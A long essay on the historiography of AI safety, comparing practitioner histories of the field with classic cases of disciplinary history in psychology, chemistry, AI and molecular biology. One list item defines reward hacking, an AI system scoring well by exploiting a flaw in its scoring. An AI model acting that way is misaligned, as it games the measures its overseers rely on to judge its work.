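# Histories of AI safety written by its own practitioners, and the present purposes they serve

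## Who writes the history of AI safety, and in what forms

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing harm from AI systems. One part of it, alignment, aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The field is young, and much of what a newcomer can read about its past comes from people who took part in it. Scholars of science have long been wary of such accounts because, they argue, scientists who write the history of their own field tend to justify what the field is doing now. The main statement of this argument is *Functions and Uses of Disciplinary Histories*, a volume that Loren Graham, Wolf Lepenies and Peter Weingart edited in 1983.

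Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) is roughly the kind of history they meant. In this series of forum posts, Ngo argues that researchers who set out to make AI safe did a great deal over the past decade to speed up its development. He also recommends agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are, as a way to align present-day neural networks. Ngo used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI and now works on agent foundations, according to a profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. He points out this overlap himself. His history may still be right, but readers can hardly judge it without knowing his position in the field.

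### Practitioner history and presentism

A disciplinary history recounts a field's past and is organised around the field as people now understand it. If the author works or has worked in the field, it is a practitioner history. Both are prone to presentism, which means selecting, describing or judging the past by present concerns or knowledge. The best-known form is Whig history, the historian Herbert Butterfield's term for histories that treat the past as progress towards the present and praise the people who contributed to that progress.

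Presentism can appear in something as small as a choice of name. *Timeline of AI safety*, a detailed online chronology, has an entry for 27 July 2000 on the founding of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2000 the organisation was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its official purpose, which the entry also gives, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It is fair to list the event under AI safety, because the founders worried about the risks and their institute later made them its main focus, but a chronicler writing in 2000 might well have listed it under attempts to build AI.

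Scientists also bring technical knowledge to history that outsiders lack. Oxford University Press' *The scientist as historian* gives the example of J. R. Partington, a professor of chemistry who wrote a history of Greek fire, the Byzantine incendiary weapon. As a chemist, Partington could judge that only one of several theories of its composition fitted the descriptions of how it behaved. The equivalent in AI safety is being able to tell from an old machine-learning paper whether its method addressed a safety problem or simply made a better product. But Partington had no part in the events he described, whereas Ngo was writing about former employers and colleagues, and about a field he hopes to redirect.

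### A short chronology

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing for the blog Overcoming Bias, and his posts became the initial material for LessWrong, a discussion forum that opened in 2009 and still hosts much of the field's debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals disastrous for them, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it.

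OpenAI followed in 2015, with backing from Musk and Sam Altman. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned a largely philosophical worry into a technical agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists its five problems:

- harmful side effects
- reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring
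- oversight of systems too complex for people to check directly
- safe exploration
- behaviour in conditions unlike those of training

The same year, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in a blog post what he called prosaic alignment, which meant aligning AI built with existing methods such as deep learning, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence.

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei started Anthropic with several other former OpenAI employees. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments soon took an interest. The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both the United Kingdom and the United States set up AI safety institutes.

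The histories mostly give the same dates but differ on what the later ones mean, especially on whether OpenAI, Anthropic and ChatGPT count among the field's achievements or its mistakes.

### Four forms

A forum retrospective is a participant's published review of past events, usually with lessons drawn. It tends to be personal and full of links to old posts, and other participants can object in the comments. Writers sometimes incorporate these objections into the history. Ngo's second instalment refers readers to a comment on the first, by the long-standing LessWrong contributor Wei Dai, for details of what MIRI had planned to build. Retrospectives can also be much narrower than Ngo's. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, revisited Christiano's post ten years to the day after it appeared, on the grounds that its way of thinking had become standard "even if people forgot the original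 arguments".

Companies publish history too, generally as part of a statement about what they are doing now. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) recalls the founders' earlier work on scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly with more computing power, and uses it to explain why the company expects rapid progress. Company posts often name no individual author, so the firm as a whole stands behind them. Non-profit institutes publish similar histories. In a 2013 blog post about earlier work on the subject, MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, referred to "the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition that dominates the topic today".

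The survey or textbook chapter looks the most like ordinary scholarship. It is written in the third person, cites references and presents ideas chronologically. The fullest example is the 36-page chapter *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023). Some research papers include much shorter versions as background. *Mind the Gap!* covers the origins of AI safety in a few paragraphs before discussing its main subject, the divide between safety and ethics research, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) does much the same before its material on expert opinion. Such paragraphs may be the only history of AI safety that readers in neighbouring fields see.

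The last form is the insider book, written by a participant for the general public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, devoted a chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019) to the dispute among AI researchers over whether advanced AI was dangerous at all, a dispute in which he had taken a side. Journalists' books are easy to confuse with insider books. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) are both by people whom Ngo calls outsiders, so they are not practitioner histories, though both depend on practitioners' testimony. Hao quotes Dario Amodei on why OpenAI wanted a stronger language model, and Mallaby quotes Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety there.

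### Ten histories and their authors

The table below sets out ten accounts, covering all four forms, to help judge whether participants write most of the field's history. Three are by outsiders and are included for comparison: Hao's book, Mallaby's book, and *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 ethnography in which Ahmed and colleagues observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that close-knit networks and a shared jargon gave the community influence, at some risk of everyone thinking alike. All ten accounts are in English and easy to find. The last column is partly a guess based on where each account appeared.

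| Author and work | Author's position when writing | Form | Date | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, *What just happened?* | Independent researcher in agent foundations, formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI | Forum retrospective | 2026 | Alignment researchers, and people deciding whom to work for or fund |
| Morgan S, on "Prosaic AI alignment" | LessWrong contributor | Forum retrospective | November 2026 | LessWrong readers |
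| MIRI, post on earlier work | Research institute | Institute's post | 2013 | Supporters and people new to the subject |
| Anthropic, *Core Views on AI Safety* | AI company | Company post | March 2023 | The public, policymakers, possible recruits |
| Burden and colleagues | Burden was a postdoctoral researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Survey chapter | August 2023 | Students and academics |
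| *Mind the Gap!* | Researchers studying both AI safety and AI ethics | Background section of a paper | December 2025 | AI researchers |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | Professor and head of an AI safety centre at Berkeley | Insider book | 2019 | General public |
| Hao, *Empire of AI* | Journalist | Journalist's book | 2025 | General public |
| Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* | Journalist | Journalist's book | 2026 | General public |
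| Ahmed and colleagues | Academic researchers observing the community | Ethnography | 2024 | Scholars of science and technology |

Five of the ten histories come from people or organisations working in the field: Ngo, MIRI, Anthropic, Burden and colleagues, and Russell. Morgan S and *Mind the Gap!* are harder to place, so the total is between five and seven, which is consistent with the claim but only weak evidence for it. The proportion depends heavily on the source, since participants would have written nearly all of a random ten from LessWrong, but reporters nearly all of ten from newspapers.

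A larger sample would also not change the fact that only one of the four forms, the survey chapter, is open to outsiders. Forum retrospectives and insider books are by definition written by participants, and a company post could hardly come from anyone but the company. The claim therefore depends on how much outsiders have written in other forms, and they have certainly written some. Crooked Timber (2023), an academic group blog, carried a critical account of the "emerging field" after the Bletchley summit. It objected that the summit's idea of safety left out people who had already lost state benefits or been refused asylum through AI errors. The sample of ten works also excludes anything written in Chinese and does not measure readership. Hao's book may well have reached more people than all the forum retrospectives combined.

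None of the ten is by a professional historian of science. The closest is the ethnography, which is about how the community works now.

### In what sense AI safety is a discipline

A disciplinary history assumes that a discipline exists, but AI safety has only recently acquired most of the usual marks of one: journals, university posts, degrees and regular funding. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) called it a "nascent research community" with no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at the big machine-learning meetings. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) recounts that much of the early alignment work had come out through MIRI and the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers. ILIAD, an alignment conference, then began to publish proceedings, and the first issue contained nine workshop papers.

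A proper journal came later, when MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October 2026 that *The Alignment Journal* was open for submissions. The journal is peer-reviewed and free to read, and it pays its reviewers. Its scope would exclude much of what is called AI safety. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, the editors want work that would still matter if any particular model or dataset were deleted. They will reject benchmark papers, as well as tests of model capabilities without a conceptual advance, and for now they are unlikely to review work on ethics or governance.

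Universities have begun to create posts in AI safety. The University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* reports named chairs for two AI safety researchers, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud. The University of York has advertised a fellowship in AI and safety, funded by a philanthropic gift, that becomes a lectureship in 2028. Degree programmes are less developed. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts* describes a British centre for PhD students. *AI evaluation programme*, the website of a training course, presents the course as a foundation for "the first MSc in the field", so its organisers believed no such master's degree existed yet.

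Funding is the most developed part. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the Alignment Project, which has announced its first 60 grants and £27 million in total support. Private donors still matter a great deal, and the Alignment Journal relies on philanthropic money.

AI safety now just about exists as a discipline. Burden and colleagues used the words "academic discipline" in a paper title in 2023, three years before the Alignment Journal opened. But its members do not all mean the same thing by the discipline. York's safety group is known for assessing complex computer-based systems, an engineering tradition with its own history, while the Alignment Journal invites submissions of mathematics and theory that might apply to a future superintelligence. A historian writing for the York group would need to trace different predecessors from one writing for the journal's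 readers.

Unlike AI safety, nuclear arms control is a field that historians have had time to study. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses a book of the same name by Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, about the scientists and strategists who advised the American government on nuclear arms control. Some of the warnings discussed date from 1968. Wilson uses records, including receipts, to argue that experts at universities and think tanks gained power and money from their advisory work. Experts seldom write such accounts of themselves, and this one took more than half a century to appear.

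The founders of AI safety, by contrast, are mostly alive and still working. Christiano, for example, wrote the post that Morgan S revisits and is a main target of Ngo's criticism. He now sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Journal, though its advisers do not normally handle papers. Living founders can correct a historian's mistakes, as most of Wilson's subjects cannot. They can also choose whether to hire the historian. A good part of the record is still private. Ngo writes of a long document from around 2018 in which Dario Amodei argued that AI would improve mainly through sheer computing power. Amodei never released it, so outsiders have to ask someone who was there what it said.

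## What disciplinary histories do for the people who write them

A history of a field can help its members recruit students, win an argument about method or persuade a university to give them their own department. These are present functions of the history, things it does for people now, whether or not its author intended them. The 1983 volume on disciplinary histories makes a very general argument about such functions. The argument is easiest to judge in cases where historians have closely examined a single book or story, as they have in psychology.

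### The argument of the 1983 volume

*Functions and Uses of Disciplinary Histories* (Graham, Lepenies and Weingart, 1983) contains ten case studies and an epilogue by the editors. Five of the case studies are on the natural sciences, including two on physics, one on geology and one on the chemist Lavoisier as a possible founder myth. Four are on the social sciences, including two on psychology, and one is on classical philology, in the humanities. None is on computing or engineering, so anyone who applies the book's argument to AI safety is extending it.

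The volume's description starts with Edward Gibbon, who wrote in 1764 that the history of empires is one of human misery and the history of the sciences one of splendour and happiness. Scientists long agreed. They saw their discipline's past as a hard climb towards the truth they now possessed, and from the top they could easily tell the few forerunners of true science from the heretics and those who had simply erred. Such a history taught scientists whom to admire and, paradoxically, whom to forget. Professional historians had little part in it. The description borrows Nietzsche's image of the historian of science arriving after the harvest, merely tolerated by the scientists at their thanksgiving dinner.

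In the *Epilogue* (1983), Graham, Lepenies and Weingart list the purposes for which people had used the history of science:

- to strengthen a particular approach to science
- to glorify great scientists
- to identify a new discipline
- to justify a political order
- to establish links with earlier philosophical systems
- to herald a conceptual upheaval
- to praise science as the only activity that makes progress

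Most of these purposes, they argue, are forms of legitimation, which means making a field, method, institution or goal appear justified, in this case through an account of its past. The purposes look very different, but in each case someone, whether a scientist or a professional historian, already favours a goal and finds history useful for defending it.

Legitimation in this sense is not always conservative. A scientist who announces a conceptual upheaval is attacking established practice, and may want a history in which the establishment has been wrong for decades. Graham and his co-editors also wrote "most", which allows for histories that do something else.

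### Function, motive and truth

Three claims about a history are easily confused, and each needs its own evidence: that it serves somebody, that its author wrote it for that reason, and that it is false.

Literature reviews, the summaries of earlier work that open most scientific papers, can together serve a function that none of their writers intended. A psychologist may write one only because journals insist on it. Yet Danziger (1994), in *Does the History of Psychology have a Future?*, argues that the shallow history in such reviews helps to organise consensus among researchers.

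A history can also fail to have the effect its author wanted. Psychology textbooks used to credit Norman Triplett, who studied how competition affects performance, with the first experiment in social psychology. Haines and Vaughan challenged that claim in 1979. *The History of Psychology*, a survey of historical writing on the subject by Hilgard, Leary and McGuire (1991), reports that another researcher, Finison, looked at introductory textbooks from the years immediately afterwards and concluded that the challenge had made little or no difference. A few years may be too short a time for a correction to reach textbooks.

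A history can be useful to its author whether or not it is accurate. In his 1929 history of experimental psychology, the Harvard psychologist Edwin G. Boring traced the field back to physiology as well as philosophy. This was correct, and it was also convenient for Boring, who wanted Harvard to separate psychology from philosophy. The book's misleading portrait of the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt was convenient for him too.

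### A working test for present functions

To decide whether a history has a particular present function, a reader can ask five things about it:

1. **What does the author select?** Compare the people and events that get space with those that mattered to contemporaries.
2. **Where does the story end?** The position, method or institution that stands at the end usually looks like the result of everything before it.
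3. **What does the author recommend?** The recommendation may be open, or it may lie in the choice of heroes.
4. **Who gains if readers believe the account?** This includes reputation and students as well as money.
5. **What evidence would count against the function?**

The first four questions are of limited use because they have an answer for almost any history. Every author selects material, every story stops somewhere, and a determined critic can always find someone who benefits. The assessment therefore depends mostly on the fifth question.

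Several findings would count against the claim that a history serves a particular function. Readers may have ignored the history, in which case it did nothing for anyone. People with opposite interests may tell the same story, which suggests that they got it from the evidence. The account may have stayed the same after the supposed interest disappeared, or it may damage the author's own side. The claim is stronger if the account changes when the interest changes and no new historical evidence has turned up.

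### Boring's history of experimental psychology

Boring trained at Cornell under Edward Titchener, a British psychologist who had studied with Wundt in Leipzig and saw psychology as purely a laboratory science. He moved to Harvard in 1922 and published his *History of Experimental Psychology* in 1929. It became the standard text. Hilgard and colleagues cite a survey, published in 1962, in which 75% of the undergraduate psychology programmes with a history course used it as their main textbook.

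Boring was open about his principle of selection. By experimental psychology he meant what he believed Wundt had meant, the laboratory study of the "generalized, human, normal, adult mind". As Lafuente (2011) points out in *De anomalía biográfica a modelo historiográfico*, a reassessment of the book, this left little room for child psychology, mental illness, individual differences or applied psychology. Applied psychology had expanded enormously since the First World War, and Boring could hardly have overlooked that, since he had worked on the army's wartime mental testing programme.

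In the closing pages of his book, Boring asked how far the new psychology had justified itself, and he excused its modest results partly by pointing to its unresolved conflict with philosophy. He remarked that American psychologists had been free to concentrate on experiments except where universities kept them in the same administrative unit as the philosophers. Harvard was one of those universities, and Boring had arrived there with what he later called a mission to rescue psychology from the philosophers. He ended the book by advising psychology to give up its philosophical inheritance and get on with its own business.

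Harvard gave psychology its own department in 1934. When Boring revised the book in 1950, he no longer thought the field needed much justifying. In 1929 he had complained that psychology had produced no great psychologists, but he now counted four great men in its tradition: Darwin, Helmholtz, William James and Freud. Darwin, Helmholtz and James had all died before he made that complaint.

This is close to the evidence the test requires, because the conflict ended and the history changed. But psychology had also changed over those 21 years. Laboratories had taken up learning and motivation, and a historian might reasonably wait before judging anyone's posthumous influence. Boring joked that a history needs revising because psychology is like a family that acquires a whole new set of ancestors whenever one of its members marries.

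Titchener was among those who gained from Boring's accounts. In *Edwin Garrigues Boring* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences memoir first published in 1973, Boring's former student S. S. Stevens wrote that these accounts had "brought Titchener back to life". Boring gained too, because he had been Titchener's prize pupil and Titchener now stood near the end of a distinguished line.

Historians have disagreed about which rivals the book was aimed at. John O'Donnell, in a 1979 article on Boring's uses of history, pointed to applied psychology. In Lafuente's summary, O'Donnell saw the book as an attempt to make psychology look more scientific than its growing applied side suggested. This fits the encyclopedia entry *Boring, Edwin Garrigues*, which describes the popularity of applied psychology in the early 1920s as a challenge to Boring's plans for experimental work at Harvard, where money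 was so tight that he often paid his secretary himself. Franz Samelson, writing in 1980, thought one of Boring's main messages was that psychology should be independent of philosophy.

The book could have served against both rivals. Samelson's reading has more direct support, because Boring stated the recommendation on his last page. Boring's neglect of applied psychology is harder to interpret. It might have been a tactic, but it also followed from a definition he had learned from Titchener long before he had a laboratory at Harvard to defend.

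Psychologists who reread Wundt around the 1979 centenary of his laboratory found that Boring, following Titchener, had portrayed him as far more of an experimentalist than he was, and critics accused Boring of inventing a past. Wundt had also written at length on what he called the psychology of peoples, a study of culture and language that did not fit the picture of a pure laboratory scientist.

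Some of Boring's reasons for writing the book were personal, including embarrassment at never having studied in Germany and pressure to publish. His interest in history also predated the quarrels of the 1920s. In 1912 Titchener had his junior colleagues prepare a course of 200 lectures from German sources and told them to present each topic historically. Boring later called this the beginning of his knowledge of the subject. These facts weaken the claim that he intended the book as a weapon, but they matter much less to the claim that it had that effect.

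*E.G. Boring* (Cerullo, 1988) raised a different objection, arguing that Boring was a moderate by the standards of his time who tried to accommodate different views of psychology, and that the decline of his reputation seemed to reflect new ideas about what psychological science should be. If this is right, the critics' histories also served a present purpose, and a reader should put the same five questions to them. Boring himself, in *The Psychology of Controversy* (1929), his December 1928 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, described the work of the exact sciences as precise observation mixed with personal prejudice and ambition.

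The case that the book served a present purpose is good overall, and strongest for the purpose of making psychology independent of philosophy. It is weakest on the book's effect. Harvard split the department five years after the book appeared, but the timing alone does not show that the book persuaded anybody. An effect on students is much more plausible, because for decades most students who took a history course in American psychology departments read it.

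### Textbooks and chosen ancestors

Psychology teaches its students more of its own history than most sciences do. One bibliography lists 180 English-language textbooks on the history of psychology up to 1988. Most psychologists know their field's past from these textbooks rather than from works of research, and Mitchell Ash's chapter in the 1983 volume is about them.

*The Self-Presentation of a Discipline* (Ash, 1983) opens with earlier complaints about how psychology's history was written. The historian Robert Young had called the history of psychology "an avocation with very uneven standards", consisting mostly of biographies of great psychologists, long literature reviews and uncritical chronicles of progress. Walter Weimer, a psychologist, had accused textbook authors of "crypto-justificationism", meaning that they presented the past as a continuous path to the present, thereby justifying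 the present without saying so. Weimer traced the habit to an outdated philosophy of science that psychologists had held since the 1940s.

Ash went beyond complaining about quality. As Hilgard and colleagues summarise it, he argued that textbooks had played a deliberate and vital part in how psychology presented itself as a discipline, provided their authors had designed them for that purpose. The condition is sensible, since some textbooks exist mainly because a course needs one, and it would be odd to credit their authors with a strategy.

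Samelson's best-known example is social psychology's choice of a founder. In his 1954 historical chapter for the field's standard handbook, the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed the French philosopher Auguste Comte as the nearest thing the field had to one. Comte died in 1857, decades before anyone ran an experiment in social psychology, but he had founded positivism, the doctrine that knowledge should rest on observation and scientific method. That made him a flattering ancestor for a young field whose members wanted it to be a science. In 1974 Samelson argued that some of the remarks and accomplishments Allport credited to Comte were not Comte's. He called the result an "origin myth", and other writers adopted the term.

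The test gives a fairly clear result for Allport, who selected the parts of Comte that resembled modern social science and so gave the field a famous forerunner. This conclusion would be weaker if Comte's plans had influenced the first social psychologists, because Allport would then have had an ordinary historical reason to name him. Allport may not have known that he was stretching the record, since a scholar who expects to find a forerunner can sincerely misread an old book.

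The 1983 volume also includes Ulfried Geuter's chapter on German psychology, *The Uses of History for the Shaping of a Field*. Geuter is best known for his research on psychology under the Nazis. West German psychologists avoided this subject for so long that he described it as taboo in 1980. Students at some universities noticed that part of the literature from 1933 to 1945 had disappeared from the psychology library. A discipline can protect its reputation by leaving a period out of its history. Such an omission is hard to detect from the histories alone, so a reader who applies the test to them needs some outside knowledge of what they might have included.

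### The official history of the perceptron

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured a rival approach, proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not perform certain tasks, such as telling whether all the parts of a figure were connected. For years the usual story in AI was that researchers gave up on neural networks because these proofs had shown they were a dead end.

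In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that that story owed a great deal to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Symbolic AI was becoming the established way of doing AI research, with control over money and positions. A history in which mathematical proofs had eliminated the competition helped to legitimize it. The meaning of the proofs had been much more open to argument among the researchers involved than this history suggested.

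The example separates a history's function from its truth, because Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct. The theorems did not show that networks with more layers would fail as well. Minsky and Papert suspected this but presented it as a judgement that still needed checking, whereas the official history presented it as a result.

Olazaran found that after neural network research revived in the 1980s, people rewrote its history. In the new version, the 1969 proofs applied only to the simplest networks, and researchers had since found ways to train better ones. Unlike Boring's revised edition, this revision had new technical evidence behind it, since multilayer networks now worked. That evidence was relevant to whether the pessimists had been right about the technology, but people also changed their accounts of why researchers had left the field around 1970, which the evidence could not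 establish.

### Wilson's "imagined pasts"

The histories discussed so far have been books, chapters and stories about famous controversies, but Wilson (2017), a historian at Leeds, argues in *Science's Imagined Pasts* that scientists write history all the time, because a paper normally starts with some. In the literature review, the author selects, arranges and assigns value to earlier work, and so constructs the past to which the new paper contributes. Journals will not publish a paper without this history. Wilson concludes that making an imagined past, "a fanciful genealogy", is a necessary part of doing any science.

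Wilson distinguishes an interior audience of scientists from an exterior audience, the wider public, which gets anniversary celebrations and the cult of Newton or Darwin. He complains that historians have studied history aimed at the public far more than history aimed at scientists, though scientists need the latter for their own work.

Imagined pasts can exaggerate continuity or change. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, had noticed exaggerated continuity in textbooks that make earlier scientists appear to have worked on today's problems. Wilson adds cases of exaggerated change. For instance, there was no "classical" physics until Max Planck defined it as what the new physics had left behind.

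His richest example is Gregor Mendel, taken from a 1981 book by Augustine Brannigan. Brannigan disputed nearly all of the usual account, in which Mendel founded genetics in the 1860s, the world forgot him for more than thirty years, and biologists rediscovered him in 1900. He argued that Mendel was studying hybrids as an alternative to evolution in explaining where species come from, and that other researchers on hybrids cited him widely. The biologists who took him up in 1900, notably William Bateson, believed that evolution moved in sudden leaps. Mendel's results were useful to them in their dispute with the biometricians, who believed in small continuous changes. Bateson and his allies thus gained a founder for their side of a dispute in which Mendel had taken no part.

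Wilson's claim that every science does this, and must, is stronger than his evidence. He relies mainly on famous cases such as Mendel, which historians study because the standard story is wrong. A literature review has to be selective, but that doesn't make it fanciful, and many reviews are probably dull and accurate. Wilson is still right about the weaker claim that researchers cannot avoid giving some account of the past, and that this account affects which new work looks like the natural next step.

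Audiences are less clearly separated in AI safety. Anyone can read LessWrong, and a company's post about its origins may reach recruits, regulators and rival researchers all at once. An author who knows this may write for several audiences, so the place of publication is weak evidence of the intended audience.

### Whether "legitimation" covers too much

Saying that a history legitimates something doesn't help much in reading it if every history does. The anthropologist David Mills comes close to saying that every history does when he writes, in *Why Disciplinary Histories Matter*, that telling a discipline's past "always legitimates some forms and traditions" of knowledge above others. In one sense he must be right, because an author has to leave things out, and whatever stays in gains a little standing. By that standard, even J. R. Partington's history of Greek fire legitimated something,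 perhaps the use of chemistry in settling historical questions, and the concept doesn't help much in distinguishing his work from Boring's.

Collini (1988), in *"Discipline History" and "Intellectual History"*, supports a narrower version of the claim that disciplinary histories legitimate. He describes discipline history as "writing history backwards": the author starts from the present consensus, or from what one party would like it to be, and praises the people who led up to it. Rival parties may each assemble their own great predecessors to support their claims in a current struggle for power. On this version, anyone who says that a history legitimates should be able to name what it legitimates, for whom and against which rival. Boring's history legitimates independence for the Harvard experimentalists against the philosophers. Partington's seems to legitimate nothing in this sense, since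 no dispute among chemists depended on the composition of Greek fire.

The narrower version also allows other uses of the past. Collini has no quarrel with scientists who read old authors to build theories, to get ideas or out of "tribal piety". The historian Roger Smith lists ten reasons for studying psychology's history, among them criticism, self-knowledge, keeping a diverse field together and simple interest in the past. Hilgard and colleagues favour unity, and end their survey by suggesting that, as psychology splits into specialities, history may be the only vantage point from which it still looks coherent.

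Promoting unity is sometimes just a way to legitimate the discipline as a whole, but the two purposes can produce different histories. An author who wants to hold a field together has reason to be generous to all its branches, while one who wants a particular branch to win has reason to rank them. Boring's narrow definition of psychology in 1929 is what one would expect from an author favouring one branch, and the broader edition of 1950 is closer to what one would expect from an author seeking unity.

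Critical history is a more awkward case. Hilgard and colleagues contrast it with "ceremonial" history, and say that critical historians have little interest in legitimating the assumptions of present-day psychology. But they also note that many of these historians are committed to social constructionism, the view that knowledge is a product of social life, which is itself a position within psychology. Criticizing the dominant school usually helps another one. Richard Ngo's history of AI safety does something similar by making a case for agent foundations.

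The objection therefore holds against Mills's "always" and any attempt to divide historians into those with present purposes and those without. It does not apply to Samelson's claim that Boring's book was partly a plea for independence from philosophy, which is specific enough that letters or department records from Harvard in the 1920s could still prove it wrong.

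## Choosing founders, forerunners and a starting date

Gordon Allport presented Auguste Comte as the founder of social psychology, and William Bateson presented Gregor Mendel as the founder of genetics. Each choice supported a particular idea of what the field was. A founder myth is a story that credits a field's beginning to one person or event and leaves out what does not fit. Its omissions can mislead even if every statement in it is true. A forerunner is an earlier figure whom later writers credit with anticipating the field. Forerunners are easy to find because they do not need to have influenced anyone.

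AI safety has several candidates for founder and for forerunner, and its histories start anywhere from 1950 to 2016. Chemists and molecular biologists have had similar arguments about their own fields, and historians have had longer to study those arguments.

### Lavoisier and the definition of chemistry

Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as a reaction with oxygen, which overthrew the older theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. French chemists of the nineteenth century went further and credited him with founding chemistry as a science. It helped that his main textbook came out in 1789, the year of the French Revolution.

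In *Between History and Memory*, Bensaude-Vincent (1996) asked again, as she had in her chapter for the 1983 volume, whether the story of Lavoisier as the founder of chemistry was a myth. The earlier chapter describes an 1836 lecture in which the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas claimed that nothing in Lavoisier's theory had since needed changing. Yet Lavoisier had thought that all acids contain oxygen, and chemists had known for years that some do not. The founder story also left out the academic discipline of chemistry that existed before Lavoisier, and the teachers, translators and lesser-known chemists who helped spread his system. Historians have known about the earlier discipline since the early twentieth century, but French chemists went on honouring Lavoisier as the founder, and the French Academy of Sciences declared 1994, the bicentenary of his death, the Year of Chemistry.

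Bensaude-Vincent did not conclude that scientists, unlike historians, have only legends instead of facts. Marcellin Berthelot, a leader of French chemistry, was among the first to read Lavoisier's manuscripts, and in 1890 he published a book in which he denied that Lavoisier was infallible. One reviewer thought Berthelot had deliberately tarnished Lavoisier's glory. Yet he still insisted that the revolution in chemistry was the work of a solitary genius.

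*Demarcation Debates* (Meinel, 2005) showed that German chemists chose founders to suit their idea of chemistry. Textbook authors who believed in atoms started with John Dalton and Amedeo Avogadro, while opponents of atomism preferred Dumas, Auguste Laurent and Charles Gerhardt. Chemists who thought their science was about the properties of substances complained that Lavoisier had never discovered a new substance, and some classed him as a physicist. Wilhelm Ostwald, who hoped to create a science of energy called energetics, suggested that if Lavoisier had founded any discipline, it was energetics.

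National pride made the dispute worse. In 1868 Adolphe Wurtz opened a chemical dictionary by declaring chemistry a French science that Lavoisier had founded. Two years later, as France and the German states went to war, Jacob Volhard published a long historical article arguing that Lavoisier was not a chemist at all.

Some of these authors dropped Lavoisier for ordinary reasons. By the middle of the century chemists were working on organic compounds and molecular structure, which owed little to him. But no historical discovery about the 1780s explains why Volhard denied that he was a chemist at all.

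### The phage school and its rivals

In 1966 colleagues of Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, published *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology* in his honour. Delbrück's circle in the United States had used phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, to study how genes work. A book in someone's honour is naturally about that person's friends, but the title presented their story as the origin of a whole science.

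Kendrew (1967), in *How molecular biology started*, reviewed the book for Scientific American and objected that it had left out another school, which worked out the three-dimensional structure of large molecules, mainly with X-rays and largely in Britain. John Kendrew belonged to that school and had shared a Nobel Prize in 1962 for the structures of proteins. He was defending his own laboratory's place in history, but he was also right. Olby (1990) writes in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* that molecular biology seemed new in the 1950s because it combined structural work with genetics.

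Biochemists had a claim as well. Joseph Fruton, who never accepted that molecular biology was distinct from biochemistry, suggested that the phage volume owed something to the public esteem of Kendrew's Cambridge laboratory. If so, each side was writing its history with the other in mind. The argument has not quite ended. *Structural and molecular biology* (Ferry, 2023) describes both the origin of the term and its exact meaning as disputed.

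### Rival definitions of AI safety

Where AI safety began likewise depends on what AI safety is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three conceptions of the field:

- **The Safety Conception:** research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation.
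- **The Catastrophic Conception:** AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems.
- **The Engineering Conception:** AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in systems such as aircraft and works out how to reduce them. On this view, a project's methods decide whether it belongs.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if asked but behave as if the Catastrophic one were true. The choice affects what researchers have to read, who gets funding and which experts governments consult, and it can also affect the law. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two standards, either of which a model could meet while failing the other: the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counts discrimination as a safety problem, and SB 1047, a Californian bill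 about mass casualties and very large financial losses.

The histories offer at least four beginnings. Technical papers often choose one in a sentence or two. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024), for instance, traces worries about intelligent machines to a 1950 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, then sets the early worries aside as largely speculative. Longer accounts usually give more space to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with setting the early technical agenda. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) places the field in a much older line of work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks.

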